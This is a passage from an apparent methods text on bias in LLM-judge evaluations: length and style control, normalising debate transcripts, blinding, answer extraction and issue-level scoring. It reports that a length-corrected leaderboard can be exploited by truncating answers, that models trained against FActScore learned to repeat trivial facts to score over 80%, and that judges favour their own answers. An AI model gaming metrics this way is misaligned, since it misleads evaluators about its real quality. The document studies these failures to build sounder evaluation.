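An LLM judge's verdicts can take the place of the votes. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this before LMSYS published its version, which cites their work. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The judge returns its probability of preferring the tested model, and the average is the model's win rate. Dubois and colleagues fitted these probabilities with

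$$\text{log-odds} = \theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x$$

Here $\theta$ is strength, $\ell$ is length, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, $d_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and $\psi$ allows that difficulty to affect some models more than others. Because $\tanh$ levels off, an answer that is already much longer than the other answer gains little from extra length. To get the corrected win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. Unlike Arena, they fit a separate length weight $\phi_m$ for each model, so that adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores.

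They tested the correction by telling the same models to be brief or to give as much detail as possible:

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to verbose | Corrected win rate, concise to verbose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |

For GPT-4 Turbo, a single sentence in the prompt had changed the score by 41 points, and the correction reduced that gap to about 10. The remaining gap could be length bias that the regression did not remove, or the concise answers could actually be worse. For the other two models, the gap hardly narrowed in absolute terms, although it shrank relative to their higher corrected scores.

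Dubois and colleagues also compared the leaderboard with Chatbot Arena's. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance ($p = 0.07$). The corrected judge agrees better with people, but the Arena ranking of the time had no style control, so it included people's own taste for long answers. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena probably has biases and treat it as a "silver standard".

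Applying the method to another judge requires refitting the weights, because some newer judges score padded answers lower instead of higher.

### When longer answers are better for a reason

The regression can't show why longer answers win. In the numerical example, suppose A's answers are long because A checked its result and explained the check, and voters rewarded the check but didn't care about length. The vote counts could be the same. The regression would then still give length a weight of 0.81 and rank B first, although A had written the better answer in most of the comparisons. It would over-correct by removing part of A's advantage in quality.

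LMSYS recognises this problem. Its analysis is observational, since nobody varied the length of an answer while holding the rest fixed. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step explanation, which could make an answer both longer and better, and it announced plans for randomised trials. Arena gives the same warning about tone. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask the chatbot to insult them. For those visitors, a correction for tone would treat the harshness they asked for as mere style.

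Dubois and colleagues showed that someone could exploit over-correction. They cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the shortened answers lost and the intact ones won, a regression without safeguards attributed the losses to length, and the correction raised the altered model's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a penalty on large length weights, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first. This reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

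Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), a second leaderboard built on human votes, shows how the choice of features in the regression can determine what counts as quality. It collects votes inside a chat application, where users occasionally compare an answer from the model they are using with one from another model. Its regression controls for the model already in use and for three style features: the differences in token count, number of markdown elements and loading time. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. With all the controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth, mostly because of length, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

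Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a wait with careful thought, in which case the regression should remove the effect of loading time. But some models are slow because they reason longer before answering, and in Scale's data the reasoning versions of Claude did better on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh and the ordinary version from second to fourth. If reasoning causes both the delay and a better answer, the control lowers the model's score for the better answer too. Scale notes that factors it didn't measure could explain these preferences.

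### Features that nobody counted

The effects of any style features the regression omits remain in the models' estimated strengths. When Arena added a control for tone in 2025, some models changed rank again, so the earlier style-controlled ranking had still favored cheerful responses to some extent. Counting headers, bold text, lists and tokens would also miss most of the advantage that Li and colleagues found for boldly worded papers.

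*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) looked for shared biases in the scores of 11 to 20 LLM judges, each with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, instead of listing features in advance. If the judges responded only to quality and made unrelated mistakes, a single hidden factor would explain why their scores rise and fall together. If many of them also give long answers higher scores, the scores will show a second common pattern.

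To find these patterns, the method starts from a matrix that records how strongly each pair of judges moves together once the other judges are accounted for. It splits this matrix into two parts,

$$\Theta = S - L$$

where $S$ contains a small number of direct links between particular judges, and $L$ contains the influence of a few hidden factors on many judges at once. The method takes the strongest factor in $L$ to be quality and treats the others as confounders. It then weights each judge by how closely its scores follow the quality factor. A variant for yes-or-no verdicts and preferences divides the judges into three groups and uses the patterns across all three.

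On six datasets with numerical human scores, this method had a lower average error than every alternative Zhao and colleagues tried. The headline improvement of 26.8% is over a majority vote on one dataset. Simple averaging was already better than voting there, and the method improved on averaging by about 9%. Across the six datasets, the mean improvement was 17% over averaging and 13% over voting. On six further datasets of classifications and preferences, one of the method's two variants came first in five, but not always the same variant. On one of these, a set of Reddit preferences called SHP, the variant designed for numerical scores was 54.3% accurate, below every alternative.

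Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on answers to which GPT-4 had added either emojis and formatting or a fake citation. The emojis and formatting changed the combined score by an average of 0.51 points out of 10 with simple averaging and 0.38 with their method. The fake citations changed it by 0.33 points with simple averaging and 0.23 with their method. The method therefore removed about a quarter of the effect without anyone having to specify what to look for.

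It is hard to tell which factor is quality. Zhao and colleagues assume that the hidden factors are independent and that quality produces the strongest shared pattern. Those assumptions are reasonable for a varied collection of answers that differ more in quality than in style. But if half the outputs are debate transcripts, half are plain analyses and all the judges like debates, form could well produce the strongest pattern. The method would then weight the judges by how much they like debates. They also propose, as an alternative, choosing the factor that affects all the judges about equally, but a universal taste for debates would do that too. Their other suggestion, a small set of human ratings, would help as long as the form didn't also sway the raters.

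### Debate output against plain analysis

Style control fails completely when each system always writes in its own form. Suppose that a debate pipeline and a plain-analysis pipeline each review the same 1,000 papers, and the judge prefers the debate transcript 600 times. The style feature $z$, which marks debate form, equals 1 in every comparison. In the earlier example, the 200 comparisons at equal length fixed the strength gap. Here there are none, and the data supply only one equation, in which the strength gap and the style weight add up to 0.405. Each row of the table fits the verdicts perfectly:

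| Weight on debate form | Strength gap (debate minus plain) | Debate pipeline's win rate if both used one form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.405 | 60% |
| 0.405 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.81 | −0.405 | 40% |

If a style feature never changes for a given competitor, the model can absorb the feature's effect into that competitor's strength, as the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out. More comparisons would therefore only measure the sum of the two more precisely. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives a condition that guarantees a unique answer: no style feature can be reproduced from the competitors' identities alone. Here the debate marker fails that condition because it carries the same information as the pipeline's name.

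Software may still print an answer, but that answer will depend on a convention. A penalty on the style weight alone, like the one that Dubois and colleagues added, pushes that weight to zero and attributes the whole 0.405 to the debate pipeline. *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (2022) instead requires strengths to be uncorrelated with the features. With only these two pipelines, that rule attributes the whole gap to form and gives the pipelines equal strength, based on the same 1,000 verdicts.

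Controlling for length would not fix the comparison. The regression could estimate a weight for length, since some long analyses may be as long as some short debate transcripts. But speaker labels and rebuttals would still appear in every debate output and in no plain one, so their effect would remain in the debate pipeline's estimated strength even though the score would be described as style-controlled.

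An evaluator could estimate the style weight from other systems that write in both forms. This assumes that debate form helps every system equally, which is false if form and substance interact. New verdicts are easy to get from an LLM judge, so it is more direct to run the crossed design described earlier or to normalise the outputs before judging.

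## Reports on 44 economics papers put into one template

Style control can't separate debate form from quality when only one pipeline writes debates. Normalisation tackles the problem by changing the outputs before judging. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) used a common template to compare two debate tools with a single model, and collected rankings from both people and LLM judges.

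The papers were 44 meta-analyses in economics, which pool the results of many studies on one question. Each paper's authors received three AI reports on it and ranked them by how useful they would be for improving the paper. A frontier model wrote one report in a single pass. The other two came from mad-research and paper-workshop, multi-agent debate tools in which several AI agents argue before the tool produces its report.

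Havranek and Irsova held all the reports to a common length and template, and the authors did not know which tool had written which report. All three reports were on the same paper, so an unusually weak or difficult paper could not favour one tool by chance. The researchers also pre-registered the experiment, filing their plan in advance so that they could not pick a flattering analysis later. They had built both debate tools and expected them to win.

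The authors ranked the single pass 0.66 places better on average than mad-research (95% interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places better than paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95), which had used roughly thirty times as many tokens as the single pass. If every author ranked all three reports without ties, the ranks for each paper add up to 6, and these gaps imply average ranks of 1.59 for the single pass, 2.16 for paper-workshop and 2.25 for mad-research. An average rank of 1.59 means that the single pass ranked above the debate report in about 70% of its comparisons with one.

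The lead over paper-workshop could be small, since its interval starts at 0.16, but neither interval includes an average advantage for debate. The common length may have put the debate tools at a disadvantage, because a tool whose debate produced more points than the template could hold would have had to compress or drop some. The experiment also covers only one field, and being useful to authors who have finished a paper is a different task from helping a judge reach correct verdicts.

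### Where the AI judges disagreed with the authors

Gemini, one of the study's three AI judges, would have ranked paper-workshop first. No Gemini model had written any of the reports, so self-preference doesn't explain the ranking. Someone who picked a tool by Gemini's ranking would have paid for thirty times as many tokens and received the report that authors found less useful.

The disagreement was greater over human referee reports. Authors who remembered the report from their journal usually ranked it first and never last. In a separate exercise, the three AI judges almost always ranked the real referee report last.

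Part of this gap may come from differences between the two exercises. The authors knew which report was the referee's and were recalling it from memory, and they may have remembered it more favorably if it had helped get the paper published. Those who remembered their report may also have received better ones than those who didn't. The AI judges, meanwhile, may have read the referee report alongside the finished paper, in which the authors had already addressed some of its criticisms. If so, a judge would be right to call the report less useful for the current version, even if it had been the most useful one at the time.

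A referee report in its original form would stand out from three AI reports in a shared template, so its low rank could be due to its form, its content or both. Rewriting it into the template would remove the difference in layout, but its wording and the kind of criticism it contained could still affect how the judges ranked it.

Havranek and Irsova warn against substituting an AI judge for the author. An evaluator who still wants to use one can at least compare its assessments with those of authors first. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark that has AI agents work on open research problems, includes such a comparison. Scientists assess three AI-written follow-ups to their own papers, and the study compares their assessments with an automated grader's. The grading criteria were written before the scientists saw any of the AI papers, so the comparison also tests whether those criteria capture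 what the scientists care about when they read the papers.

### What the template rules out

The authors and Gemini ranked reports of the same length with the same layout, so Gemini can't have preferred paper-workshop because its report was longer or had more headings. Speaker labels and rounds can't explain the preference either, provided the template left no place for them.

Differences in wording could still affect the scores, depending on how an evaluator imposes the template. Telling each tool to write under fixed headings doesn't change its tone or confidence, and in the peer-review experiment by Li and colleagues, bolder claims alone raised scores by almost half a point. Having one model rewrite the finished reports makes the wording more uniform but can also change what the reports claim.

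Gemini and the authors may also have disagreed about substance. Authors know which suggestions they have already tried, which data don't exist and which comments rest on a misreading of the paper. A judge without that knowledge may credit a plausible comment that the author can see is wrong. But authors also have biases, and may favor comments that are easy to carry out or that leave the main result alone. The study measured perceived usefulness, so the authors' ranking is the right standard for that question, but it isn't a definitive measure of the quality of criticism.

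Judging each comment separately could help show where Gemini and the 44 papers' authors disagree. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which covers human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals, has an AI meta-reviewer assess whether each comment is correct, whether it would improve the paper and whether it gives enough evidence to be checked. Suppose both Gemini and the authors did the same. If the authors marked the comments Gemini rated highest as incorrect, the reversal would come from errors Gemini had missed. If they agreed on correctness but not on what would improve the paper, the reversal would come from different criteria for a useful report.

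Wording is easier to test because Havranek and Irsova published the blinded reports and the judge prompts. Another group could have one model rewrite all the reports in the same plain style, then have Gemini judge them again. If Gemini still preferred paper-workshop whichever of several models did the rewriting, the preference would be hard to attribute to wording.

### How to normalise a set of outputs

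A full normalisation has five steps:

1. Remove markdown, speaker labels and round numbers, and set tables, code and equations aside unchanged.
2. Sort the text under fixed headings, with one rule about length for all outputs.
3. Have one model rewrite every output in the same style, including those that already fit the template.
4. Check each rewrite against its original for claims that the model added, dropped or altered.
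5. Remove names and other clues to the source, shuffle the outputs and give them to the judge.

Speaker labels carry some content, so a program can't always delete them. Suppose one agent objects that a meta-analysis ignores unpublished studies, another points to the table that covers them, and the first withdraws the objection. Without the labels, the text contains both the objection and its refutation, and a reader can't tell which one is the report's final position. The normalised version should usually keep only the claims the agents held at the end of the debate, since the writer of a plain analysis also leaves out ideas they rejected on reflection. If the agents never agreed, the disagreement may be informative, so the template needs a place for it. The evaluator should settle these rules before seeing any scores.

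A template with fixed headings needs a rule for when a system has nothing to put under one of them. *SGHA* (2026) describes a system that proposes research problems, and compares its proposals with those of other systems. Each proposal goes into a packet with the same fields, such as a title, a problem statement, an evaluation plan and risks, and the judge doesn't see which system wrote it. If a system produced nothing for a field, the field stays marked as not provided, because filling it in would credit the system with something it never wrote.

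But the empty fields can identify the system. SGHA's proposals often include formal problem statements and assumptions, while its competitors' often include a motivation and an evaluation plan. The packet keeps these differences visible, which the paper presents as an advantage. It is one if a missing evaluation plan really is a weakness. If it isn't, a judge that prefers formal statements will favour SGHA for its form. Dropping every field that some system leaves empty would prevent this, but it would also remove what the other systems wrote in those fields.

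Holding reports to a common length also changes how much detail each point gets. If two reports are both 600 words and one makes twelve points while the other makes four, the first has 50 words per point and the second has 150. A judge that rewards detail may then score the report with fewer findings higher. Allowing a fixed number of words per point would avoid this, but the report with twelve points would be three times as long and any length bias would return. An evaluator can run both versions and see whether the winner changes.

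Padding the shorter report is a poor way to equalise length, because the padding would itself affect the scores. The 2026 judges in the experiments by Lukassen and colleagues marked padded answers down. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) includes a prompt for having GPT-4o make a text about 50% longer using only redundant phrasing, restated examples and elaboration of existing points, but that study padded only the worse answer in each pair, to test whether the padding would mislead judges. Cutting repetition from the longer report is safer, as long as someone checks that the cuts removed no claims.

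The rewriting step needs a single target style, because polishing each text can leave their styles different. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, for example, has GPT-4o refine the word choice, sentence structure, formality and flow of two competing answers while keeping all facts, arguments and conclusions. The model edits each answer separately to preserve the difference in style between them. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) creates a single target by having a model answer the question without seeing the two candidate answers. GPT-4.1 then rewrites both candidates in the style of that response.

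The same prompt has GPT-4.1 check its first attempt for problems such as made-up phrasing before giving a final version. This helps but isn't enough, because a model that missed a change while writing may miss it again while checking. *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026) uses a separate judge, GPT-5-Chat, which is not shown which model wrote each rewrite and scores it on qualities such as similarity of meaning and invented content. The researchers adjusted the scoring to match people's judgments on a set of rewrites.

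An overall similarity score can still miss a single lost claim in a long report. It is better to list the claims in each version and look for each one in the other, which shows what the rewriter dropped and what it added. Issue extraction, the subject of the next section, produces such lists.

### Hiding the source

Blinding means hiding from the judge which system produced an output. *PaperClaw* (2026), which describes AI agents that carry out research and write papers, uses Claude to compare the agents' papers with those from competing systems. Before the comparison, the evaluators put every paper into one template and remove author names, acknowledgements, links to code and any mention of PaperClaw or its competitors. They say this is meant to stop the judge from inferring a paper's source from its metadata or style.

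The procedure should hide metadata well, because a program can search for names and links. Style is harder to hide, since a new template changes how a paper looks but not necessarily how its sentences read. PaperClaw's judge also scores clarity, which includes organisation and figures. A uniform template makes part of the organisation the same for every paper, so an evaluator who wants to reward good organisation should score it on the originals.

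A simple way to test blinding is to ask a model to guess which pipeline wrote each normalised output. If two pipelines wrote 50 outputs each, random guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and a result of 65% would mean that clues remain. Some of these clues may be legitimate. For example, if debate pipelines tend to raise more statistical objections, the model can use that difference to guess, and normalisation should not remove it. The evaluator therefore has to read some of the correctly guessed outputs to find out which clues identified the pipeline.

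### Judge scores before and after rewriting

Untidy presentation may have little to do with a judge's worst errors. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tests LLM judges on mathematics solutions by real students, which are often less polished than a model's. The researchers took 72 solutions on which the judge's score had been wrong by 2 points or more, and rewrote each in a standard format while preserving its logic. The judge was still wrong by at least 2 points on 64 of them (88.9%). It scored two (2.8%) exactly right, up from none before the rewrite.

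Even the eight solutions that improved may not have done so because of the format. The researchers had selected these cases for their large errors, so regression to the mean could explain some of the improvement. Rewriting also did not make the students' mistakes look more like a model's. The students' incorrect steps became less predictable to another model, falling from 0.110 to 0.060 on a measure where LLMs' errors scored 0.327. These were mathematics solutions, not referee reports, but the result suggests that a human text can still be unlike a model's in a standard form, so a template might not have moved the referee reports out of last place.

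*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) studied self-preference in cases where a judge had answered a question wrongly and then had to choose between its own answer and another model's correct one. The questions were multiple-choice and concerned passages of about 4,200 words. Each answer included a choice and the reasoning for it. Five models acted as judges, and the analysis kept only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers changed.

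After another model replaced two words in each judge's own answer with synonyms, the judges recognised their own answers less often and chose the correct answer more often. People who compared 500 original and edited answers found them equal in quality. The same edits had much less effect when a judge compared two other models' answers, so the main explanation can't be that the edits made the answers worse.

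Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the stylistic difference entirely by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers sounded like the judge. This should have reduced self-preference further, but the judges recognised their own answers more often and chose the correct one less often. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once style no longer distinguished the answers, the judges favoured the one they agreed with. On this account, even when normalisation removes a judge's stylistic preference, the judge can still choose a wrong answer because it believes that answer is correct.

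Another possible explanation is that the paraphrasing model weakened an argument that contradicted its own answer. Only the competitor's answer was paraphrased, by a model that had got the question wrong. Having a third model paraphrase both answers would test this, and is also the safer way to normalise them.

Another experiment swapped the reasoning between the two answers, so that the judge's wrong choice came with its competitor's reasoning and the correct choice came with the judge's. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the correct choice. This suggests that familiar writing can sometimes outweigh a judge's earlier choice, but the judges may have found their own explanations more convincing because of either their style or their content.

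### How rewriting can create a new confound

Let $\Delta S$ be the part of the score gap between two systems that comes from substance, and $\Delta T$ the part that comes from presentation. If the two effects add up, then

$$\text{gap before} = \Delta S + \Delta T \qquad\qquad \text{gap after} = \Delta S + \Delta R$$

where $\Delta R$ is the difference between what the rewriter did to one system's scores and what it did to the other's. (This leaves out any presentation effect that survives the rewriting.) A rewriter that adds half a point to everything does no harm, because $\Delta R$ is then zero. But a debate transcript needs far more rewriting than a plain report that almost fits the template already, so the rewriter has more opportunity to change it. Normalisation improves the comparison only if $\Delta R$ is smaller than $\Delta T$.

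$\Delta R$ can be large because the rewriter repairs weak text. Reber and colleagues noticed this with typos, but a model may also supply a missing step in an argument or resolve a contradiction, which helps the weaker system most. To check for this, an evaluator can plant flaws, such as a wrong number or a conclusion that doesn't follow, in copies of some outputs and count how many survive the rewrite. The judge's penalty for the surviving flaws should also be about as large after normalisation as before.

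The rewriter may also drop qualifications. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite 397 single-sentence scientific findings, either as a paraphrase or in the style of a newspaper report. The table shows how often the rewritten sentence expressed more or less certainty than the original.

| Model | Paraphrase | Newspaper style |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% |
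| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 57.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 60.2% | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 64.0% | 69.3% |

These rates include slight changes, and some of the changes counted may be errors by the LLM judge that compared the sentences. But random errors would go in both directions about equally, whereas most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase certainty as to reduce it. If each sentence changes independently, then even at the lowest rate in the table, a paraphrase of ten findings would keep the certainty of all ten less than 1% of the time.

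The rewrite may help a cautious system in a comparison, since Li and colleagues found that judges penalise cautious claims. But the system may also lose the credit it deserved for not overclaiming, because its competitor's exaggerations now look no different from its own findings.

In experiments by Belem and colleagues, instructions to preserve certainty reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Making the rewriter always choose the most likely next word, which an evaluator might do for reproducibility, made it worse. Repeated rewriting can also add to it. In radiology reports, Claude had increased the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. The remedy that Reber and colleagues proposed could therefore add to the problem, because it sends every text through the rewriter twice.

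An evaluator can reuse the measure from that study as a check. The judge, gpt-5.4-mini, sees the original and the rewrite as Text A and Text B and decides which states the main finding with more certainty. It judges each pair in both orders, and opposite answers count as a tie. Belem and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of 129 people on 240 pairs. The judge's verdicts correlated with the consensus at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average person. The people agreed only weakly with one another, so the measure is more trustworthy when averaged over many sentences than when applied to one. Comparing the average shift in certainty for each system would show whether the rewriter had made one sound more confident than the other.

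Rewriting also gives every text some of the rewriter's style, and a judge from the same model family may favour that style. This distorts the comparison if the rewriter leaves one system's sentences mostly intact and replaces the other's. Using a rewriter from outside the judge's family reduces this risk, and repeating the comparison with a second rewriter tests for it. The choice of rewriter mattered in the peer-review experiment too, so a result that holds with only one rewriter deserves little trust.

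A template that allows only prose can lose content. A table of twenty estimates may become a sentence about the largest one, and a working program may become a description of what it does. A script can list the numbers and citations in the original and report any that are missing from the rewrite. Rewritten code can be run on the original tests. When Mahbub and Feng restyled programs, they required each new version to match the original on every test case supplied with the task, and the judges still became less likely to favour their own wrong solutions.

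It is usually safest not to rewrite tables and code, and to print them in the same format for every system. A system that produces tables will still look different from one that doesn't. To check whether the judge is rewarding the numbers or the table, the evaluator can make a second version with the same numbers in prose and compare the two scores.

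## Extracting the content first and scoring it second

An evaluator can extract the content that matters and score only that, instead of rewriting whole outputs. This is easiest when the content is a number. *MedVision* (2025) is a benchmark that tests how well vision-language models can locate organs and abnormalities in medical scans, estimate the size of tumours and lesions, and measure angles and distances.

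The benchmark's original parser, the program that extracts the answer from each response, accepted an answer only if it appeared between a particular pair of tags. A model that measured a tumour correctly but wrote the result in bold instead of between the tags got no credit. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, part of the project's documentation, describes a second reading in which a language model, Gemma 4 31B, looks for the answer anywhere in the response. The figures cover 18 models.

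| Task | Responses | Rejected by the original parser | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour and lesion size | 43,938 | 23.0% | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Angles and distances | 37,080 | 26.2% | 73.8% | 90.1% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 6.6% | 93.4% | 98.4% |

Success here means that the pipeline could read an answer, whether or not the answer was right. In every row, the rejected share and the original success rate add up to 100%. On tumours and lesions, Llama-3.2-11B's success rate rose from 14.5% to 97.9%, so the parser had missed an answer in more than four out of five responses.

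Rejection rates varied widely between models. The parser rejected 85% of Llama-3.2-11B's responses on tumours and lesions, 90.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's on angles and distances, and 40% of GLM-4.6V's on detection. Counting unreadable answers as wrong would have introduced a presentation confound, even though no LLM judge was involved.

### Why the extractor may not grade

MedVision's extractor finds the answer in a response without seeing the scan or the correct value, and it isn't asked to judge whether the answer is right. An extractor that knew the correct value could pick whichever number in a rambling response came closest to it. MedVision's extractor must also quote the sentence containing the answer. A program then looks for that sentence in the response and reads the digits from it, so a number that the evaluated model never wrote can't enter the results. The scoring formulas are unchanged,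 and any answer that the original parser found still stands.

The extractor also runs on the responses that the parser could handle, so an evaluator can measure how often the two agree. MedVision warns that the extractor's output can change from run to run even with fixed settings, so an evaluator should save the extracted answers instead of expecting to reproduce them.

A matching quote shows that the model wrote a number, but not that it gave the number as its final answer. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, includes a case where a model mentioned the correct type of software weakness while reasoning, later contradicted itself and never settled on an answer. The audit's judge must extract the stated answer before grading it, and it correctly recorded that there was none.

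In that audit, one call both extracts the answer and scores it, whereas *ScalableRAG* (2026) uses two calls. The first receives the question and the response and returns only the final answer, and the second compares that answer with the reference. This is safer because the call that has the reference answer never receives the prose surrounding the final answer.

Evaluators who care about format can still score it. For questions whose answers are lists, *ListQA* (2026) looks for each expected item anywhere in the response and reports separately whether the model produced the right kind of list. A reader can then see whether a low score reflects missing knowledge or poor formatting.

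### From a number to a list of issues

A critique has no single answer, so the extractor has to list the issues it raises. *DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that looks for weaknesses in scientific papers and stores each one as a short description, a category such as experimental rigour, and the part of the paper concerned. An extractor can fill in the same three fields from any report, whether a debate or a plain analysis. It should use the same neutral wording throughout and leave out any claim about how serious the issue is, because the evaluator assesses severity later.

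The evaluator next merges entries that describe the same problem, removes anything that identifies the source, and shuffles the entries from all the systems together. A judge then receives the original document and one entry at a time, and decides whether the problem is valid and how severe it is. A program adds up the results for each system. If two systems raised the same problem, the judge can score it once for both, so better wording can't earn one of them more credit.

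Precision and recall, the two parts of $F_1$ in the debate experiments, take this form for merged issues:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{valid issues reported}}{\text{all issues reported}} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{known problems reported}}{\text{all known problems}}$$

In the invented example with two reports on one draft paper, suppose the paper has five known problems.

| | Mentions | Issues after merging | Recall |
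|---|---|---|---|
| Report A (debate transcript) | 7 | 3 | 3/5 = 60% |
| Report B (plain prose) | 4 | 4 | 4/5 = 80% |

Report B correctly wins. If the evaluator skips the merge and counts mentions, A wins by 7 to 4. With a list of known problems, the mistake would be easy to spot, because A's recall would be 140%. Without that list, A would simply appear to have made more valid points.

Repetition can also raise precision. Suppose A had raised one more objection, which was wrong, and mentioned it only once. Then 7 of its 8 mentions would be valid (87.5%), but only 3 of its 4 distinct issues would be (75%).

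Adding up severity instead of counting issues can legitimately change the winner. Say the five problems have severities of 5, 4, 1, 1 and 1. A found the two serious problems and one minor one, while B found the second most serious problem and all three minor ones. B wins on count, 4 to 3, but A wins on severity, with 10 of the 12 points to B's 7. Both rankings are correct answers to different questions, so the evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the reports.

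There is also a case against merging. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* keeps overlapping points from a paper's human reviewers as separate entries, because those reviewers rarely overlap and a concern raised by two of them is probably important. That reasoning doesn't apply to debaters, who can copy each other's points.

### Finding out which problems exist

Measuring recall requires a list of the problems that a good critique should find, and one way to get that list is to plant the problems. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all cases where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

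These figures measure recall but not precision, because Litvak did not count false alarms. A system that flagged every sentence could do very well on this test, and the pooled reports include every system's mistakes. It's also unclear how closely planted errors resemble the ones researchers make. Omissions need special care during extraction, because a missing detail has no sentence to point to, so a form that requires a location could exclude it.

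*To Err Is Human* (2025) uses an LLM checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers, and measures the checker's precision and recall separately. To estimate precision, the researchers reviewed 316 issues that the checker had flagged in 60 published papers. For recall, they inserted 90 errors into 15 papers and ran the checker three times on each. Recall covers only the inserted errors, because nobody knew how many others the papers already contained.

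Human reviews can also provide a list, but reviewers miss things, so an AI report loses precision when it raises a real problem that no reviewer mentioned. Zou and colleagues had three senior PhD students assess 50 AI-generated weaknesses that matched human reviews poorly. The students judged 62.5% to 88.9% of them valid, depending on the system. With only about ten weaknesses per system, the results are weak evidence of which system is best, but they suggest that precision measured against human reviews is often too low.

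Someone also has to decide whether two differently worded concerns match. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026) found 56 errors in 684 automatic matches between human and AI concerns. In 59% of them, one side had bundled several demands. For example, when a human reviewer asked for more benchmarks and an AI reviewer asked for benchmarks, statistical tests and error analysis, the system called this an exact match instead of a partial one. Automatic matching was 75.4% accurate on held-out cases. Adding a verification step barely changed that (76.2%), but with 13 more worked examples, eight of them about bundled demands, accuracy rose to 88.5%.

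### Earlier methods

Researchers were scoring texts piece by piece before they applied the idea to critiques. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split model-written biographies into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each contain one piece of information. They then calculated the share of facts that Wikipedia supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{atomic facts in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{all atomic facts in } y}$$

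Whole sentences were too coarse to score, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. With human checkers, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which can search the web, 71.5%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, whose estimates were within 2% of the human scores.

The score measures only precision, so a biography with five safe facts can outscore one with forty facts and a few errors. It also weights every fact equally, as does *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version. In *Core*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can exploit this by saying something obviously true about a footballer, such as that he plays football, and then repeating it in different words. Models trained to write this way scored over 80% while conveying almost no information.

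Their remedy is a formal version of the merge. Each extracted claim $i$ gets a weight $w_i$, and a program chooses which claims to keep ($x_i = 1$) and which to drop ($x_i = 0$):

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{with } x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ whenever claim } i \text{ implies claim } j \text{ or the reverse}$$

Another condition limits how many of the chosen claims may lack support in the original text. Each claim's weight is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability of the claim given only obvious statements about the topic. A claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a weight of about 2.3. In critiques, remarks such as "more data would help" would get little weight under the same rule because they fit almost any paper.

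*Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) applies a related idea to judging debates. A model analyses the speeches one at a time, using its notes on the earlier ones, and the final verdict is based on the notes instead of the full transcript. The judge writes its comments first, and a separate call turns them into scores or a verdict.

In 22 competition debates, each between four teams, Debatrix running on GPT-3.5 Turbo named a winning team 51.5% of the time. GPT-4 did so 34.8% of the time when it read whole debates. But most of these debates had two winning teams, so random guessing would be right 43% of the time, and always naming the Opening Opposition team would be right 73% of the time. The result is weak evidence that Debatrix's verdicts were good.

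The Debatrix results are better evidence about position bias. GPT-4 gave all 66 of its verdicts (three per debate) to the two teams that spoke in the second half, including 56 to the team that spoke last. Debatrix gave those two teams 32 verdicts, while correct verdicts would give them about 24. Reading the speeches one at a time seems to have removed most of the preference for late speakers. But the notes can also include comments on the quality of the arguments and language, so Liang and colleagues did not separate extraction from grading as strictly as MedVision does.

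### Checking and ranking the issues

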